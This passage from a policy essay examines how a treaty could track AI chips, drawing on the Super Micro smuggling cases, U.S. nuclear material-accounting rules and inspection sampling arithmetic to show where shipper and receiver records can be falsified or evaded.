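Almost all of this is still allegation, and the Justice Department says in its announcement that the defendants are presumed innocent. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea settles his guilt on those counts, but it does not prove the case against the other two defendants or every detail in the indictment.

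Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, which gave Liaw's trial date as 2 November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reported that the trial had been postponed to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to his defence. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the indictment's allegations as unproven in court.

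Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and its chief executive says the defendants deceived the company. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry is investigating possible false declarations over server purchases. On 13 November the ministry complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes.

### When staff at both ends lie

If a clerk at the shipping site lists 1,152 chips but loads only 1,080, and an accomplice at the receiving site signs for 1,152, the two records will match. The receiver's inventory will then include a rack of 72 chips that never arrived.

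American nuclear rules address this kind of collusion. Section 74.41 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers plants with material of "moderate strategic significance", such as 10 kg or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. As at plants with the most dangerous material, their accounting systems must detect falsification by any single employee. They must also detect falsification by two people acting together if at least one has authorised access to the material.

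Section 74.43 lists the controls that make this possible. The plant must separate accounting from production, give every item a unique identity and a recorded location, and document each move between areas. It must take a physical inventory at least every nine months, with procedures to ensure that every item is listed exactly once. It must also have the whole system independently reviewed at least every 18 months.

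Two dishonest employees would find these controls hard to beat. If a storekeeper stole a drum and a bookkeeper recorded it as still in stock, the inventory team would look for it and find it missing. If the bookkeeper deleted the entry instead, the supplier's record would still show that the plant had received the drum.

The two clerks in the chip example work at different sites, which makes their collusion easier to detect because each site has only one dishonest clerk. A receiving site with the same controls would find the rack missing at its next inventory, or possibly earlier, when the rack failed to attest. The receiving clerk could delay this by listing the rack as awaiting installation, so someone else should check the holding area.

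The conspiracy alleged in the Super Micro case goes well beyond this standard. Prosecutors describe three defendants, one of whom sat on the manufacturer's board, working with executives of the buyer and several brokers. A system built to catch any two employees working together might not catch five or six people with that much authority. Requiring plants to detect larger conspiracies would help only up to a point, because the conspiracy could include the people who run the checks.

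Section 74.41 does not cover collusion by a state because it assumes that the regulator is honest and that thieves are hiding from their own management. It places duties on a licensed company, which writes a control plan that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves and enforces. A government that ordered a diversion could instruct the regulator and the management of both sites to cooperate. The checks might still expose the false records, but only to people who already knew about them. The nuclear system deals with governments separately, through IAEA inspections.

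### When one state controls both ends

A critic could fairly argue that reconciling records of domestic transfers is worthless against the government that a treaty most needs to watch, because that government could have both sites file the same false list with the custodian.

The usual reply is that a false entry has to survive later inspection. Each entry gives a serial number, an identity key and an address, so a treaty inspector can go to that address months later and ask for that chip. This makes chips easier to check than uranium. A state could try to fill a gap in a uranium store with similar material borrowed from another plant, but a borrowed chip would respond to the inspector's challenge with its own key, and the register would list it somewhere else, so the state would have to produce the missing chip itself.

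How long the lie would last depends on how many chips the inspectors test. In an invented example, a state declares 288,000 chips, as many as the example's operator receives in a year. Inspectors arrive unannounced four times a year and each time pick 1,000 serial numbers at random. If D chips exist only on paper, the chance of having picked at least one of them after v visits is

1 − (1 − 1,000/288,000)^(D × v)

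| Chips that exist only on paper | Time they would need to reach the MIRI draft's limit, as H100s | Found at one visit | Found within a year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Nearly two years | 6% | 21% | 51% |
| 72 | A little over five months | 22% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,152 | About ten days | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At 15 minutes a test and $100 an hour, testing 1,000 chips would cost $25,000 in labour per visit, so the inspectors could afford to test several thousand. Time is the bigger problem. A state that diverted a whole shipment would almost certainly be exposed at the next visit, but it could complete a banned training run with the chips in about ten days. If visits come at random times, averaging four a year, the chance of one falling within any given ten days is about one in ten. Installing a thousand chips in a hidden building would take longer than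 ten days, which would give the inspectors more time, but probably not enough to rely on.

The reply is therefore strongest against a state that wants to keep its diversion secret for years, and weakest against one that needs a few weeks and doesn't mind being found out afterwards.

Whether an inspection finds missing chips also depends on how the inspectors work. If the state gets several days' notice, it can truck the missing chips back. The inspectors would have to test each sampled chip without a network connection, so that a chip hidden elsewhere could not respond in its place. They would also have to witness the destruction of any chip that the state writes off.

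When one government controls both sites, a match between their records proves very little on the day it is made. The transfer records are still worth having, because without them the government could explain any missing chip by saying that it had moved to another site last week. If every move must be registered within two working days, the government has to commit to a location for each chip before it knows which chips the inspectors will pick.

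### After the receiver has signed

A receiver can also file an accurate list and sell the chips the next day. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* describes a similar allegation by Taiwanese prosecutors in another case involving Super Micro. Super Micro sold a Taiwanese firm 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and delivered them in three batches. According to the prosecutors, the firm's original customer could not pay when the first two batches arrived, and the firm found two buyers in mainland China instead.

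All 130 servers reached the firm, so the seller's and buyer's records would have matched. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, the servers would hold 1,040 chips. The last 56 servers were due to leave for Japan when Taiwanese customs asked for an export permit for strategic goods. One of the suspects allegedly applied with false information, which exposed the scheme.

Super Micro and Nvidia both sent staff to look at the data centre in September 2025, but this earlier check failed. Prosecutors say a manager in Nvidia's Taiwan office knew the buyer was passing off a price quotation as a lease, and knew the space it had rented could not hold 130 servers. He allegedly kept this from the Nvidia staff doing the check. Prosecutors have charged him and several others, including a project manager at the data centre, who denies the charges. The project manager told the court that the data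 centre was like a landlord and that customers in the industry often move their servers.

A treaty would have to close the gap that allows the landlord defence. Many companies keep their servers in buildings that belong to somebody else. If only the owner of the chips files accounts, the building's operator can watch the chips leave and report nothing. The treaty could make both responsible and require the operator to report any declared server that leaves the building.

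Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, has pleaded guilty in a smuggling case over $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors, who also charged his company, said that he bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and that the export papers described them as goods such as adapter cards. They also said that the company was a shell with almost no assets, and that more than $50 million in transfers linked to China paid for the scheme.

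The supplier's sales record and Hsu's purchase record could have matched on every chip. Under the MIRI draft, the sale would have needed prior approval, and a buyer with no data centre should not have received that approval. Someone would have to visit the site to check, since both the New York and the Taiwanese allegations involve false leases.

An unannounced inventory is the most direct check on chips that do reach a real data centre. A location check works continuously, but only while the chips are running. It might be most useful when a chip that normally reports every day stops, because the custodian can then ask to see it that week. Data centres also switch machines off for ordinary reasons, so each site would have to report planned outages to avoid many false alarms.

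### Chips that nobody declared

On 5 June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in its free trade zone. The paperwork described them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October, officers found another 30 servers in the same zone, also falsely described and worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both shipments had come from abroad and were due to leave for another Asian country without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025.

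Customs officials believe that one syndicate was behind both the June and October seizures. They link it to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Those two seizures alone come to about 102 million ringgit. Officials have not said where the servers came from or who was going to receive them, and the investigation is still open. The seizures also don't show how many similar shipments got through.

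At eight chips per server, the two shipments would have held 816 chips. A treaty's accounts would have shown no shipper/receiver difference if neither the sender nor the buyer was a declared site. Comparing two countries' trade figures, as Epoch AI did for servers, could also miss the shipments, because both customs offices might record the same false description. Officers found the shipments by inspecting the cargo.

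With a register, officers could have looked up the serial numbers of the discovered chips to learn whether they had no entry or belonged to a declared site, which would then have had to explain how the chips left.

To find undeclared chips without waiting for a lucky inspection, the treaty body would have to know how many chips exist:

undeclared chips = chips made − chips in the accounts − chips certified as destroyed

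Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with enrichment plants, which could secretly make more enriched uranium than they report. Section 74.33 requires these plants to run a detection programme that is independent of production and gives "high assurance" of finding unauthorised production. The plant's overall balance must also be precise enough that twice its standard error is less than 5 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25 percent of the active inventory, whichever is larger.

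A chip factory's output is harder to count than a delivery because many of the chips on each wafer, the silicon disc they are cut from, don't work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, and reports that 80 percent of the chips, or 480,000, work. If the true share were 81 percent, the factory would have 6,000 undeclared working chips, more than five of the example's shipments. Even an error equal to the nuclear tolerance of 0.25 percent would amount to 1,200 chips a month. A treaty body that knew only the number of wafers would have to rely on bulk accounting, with its measurement error.

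The factory could return to item accounting by numbering every chip by its position on a numbered wafer, including the ones that fail. Every chip would then have to be either in the register or in the scrap. In the example, 120,000 chips a month would go to scrap, and an inspector could ask to see a random sample of them. If 1,152 working chips had been falsely recorded as scrap, about 310 checks would give the inspector a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 17 had been, the inspector would need more than 19,000 checks for the same chance.

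Memory shipments provide a second way to count chips, because each finished AI chip needs several stacks of fast memory, usually made by a different company. If the memory makers supplied enough stacks for 500,000 chips and the packaging plant reported 480,000, the plant would have to show the remaining stacks or explain what happened to them. The comparison is only approximate because packaging also ruins some parts, but a factory that wanted to hide chips would need the memory makers to falsify their records too.

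Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to count. Manufacturers know how many they made and who bought them first, but resellers may have passed them on several times since. The production total might show that 50,000 chips are missing worldwide without showing which country has them. Customs seizures could help show where some of them went, because a seized chip's serial number identifies its first buyer.
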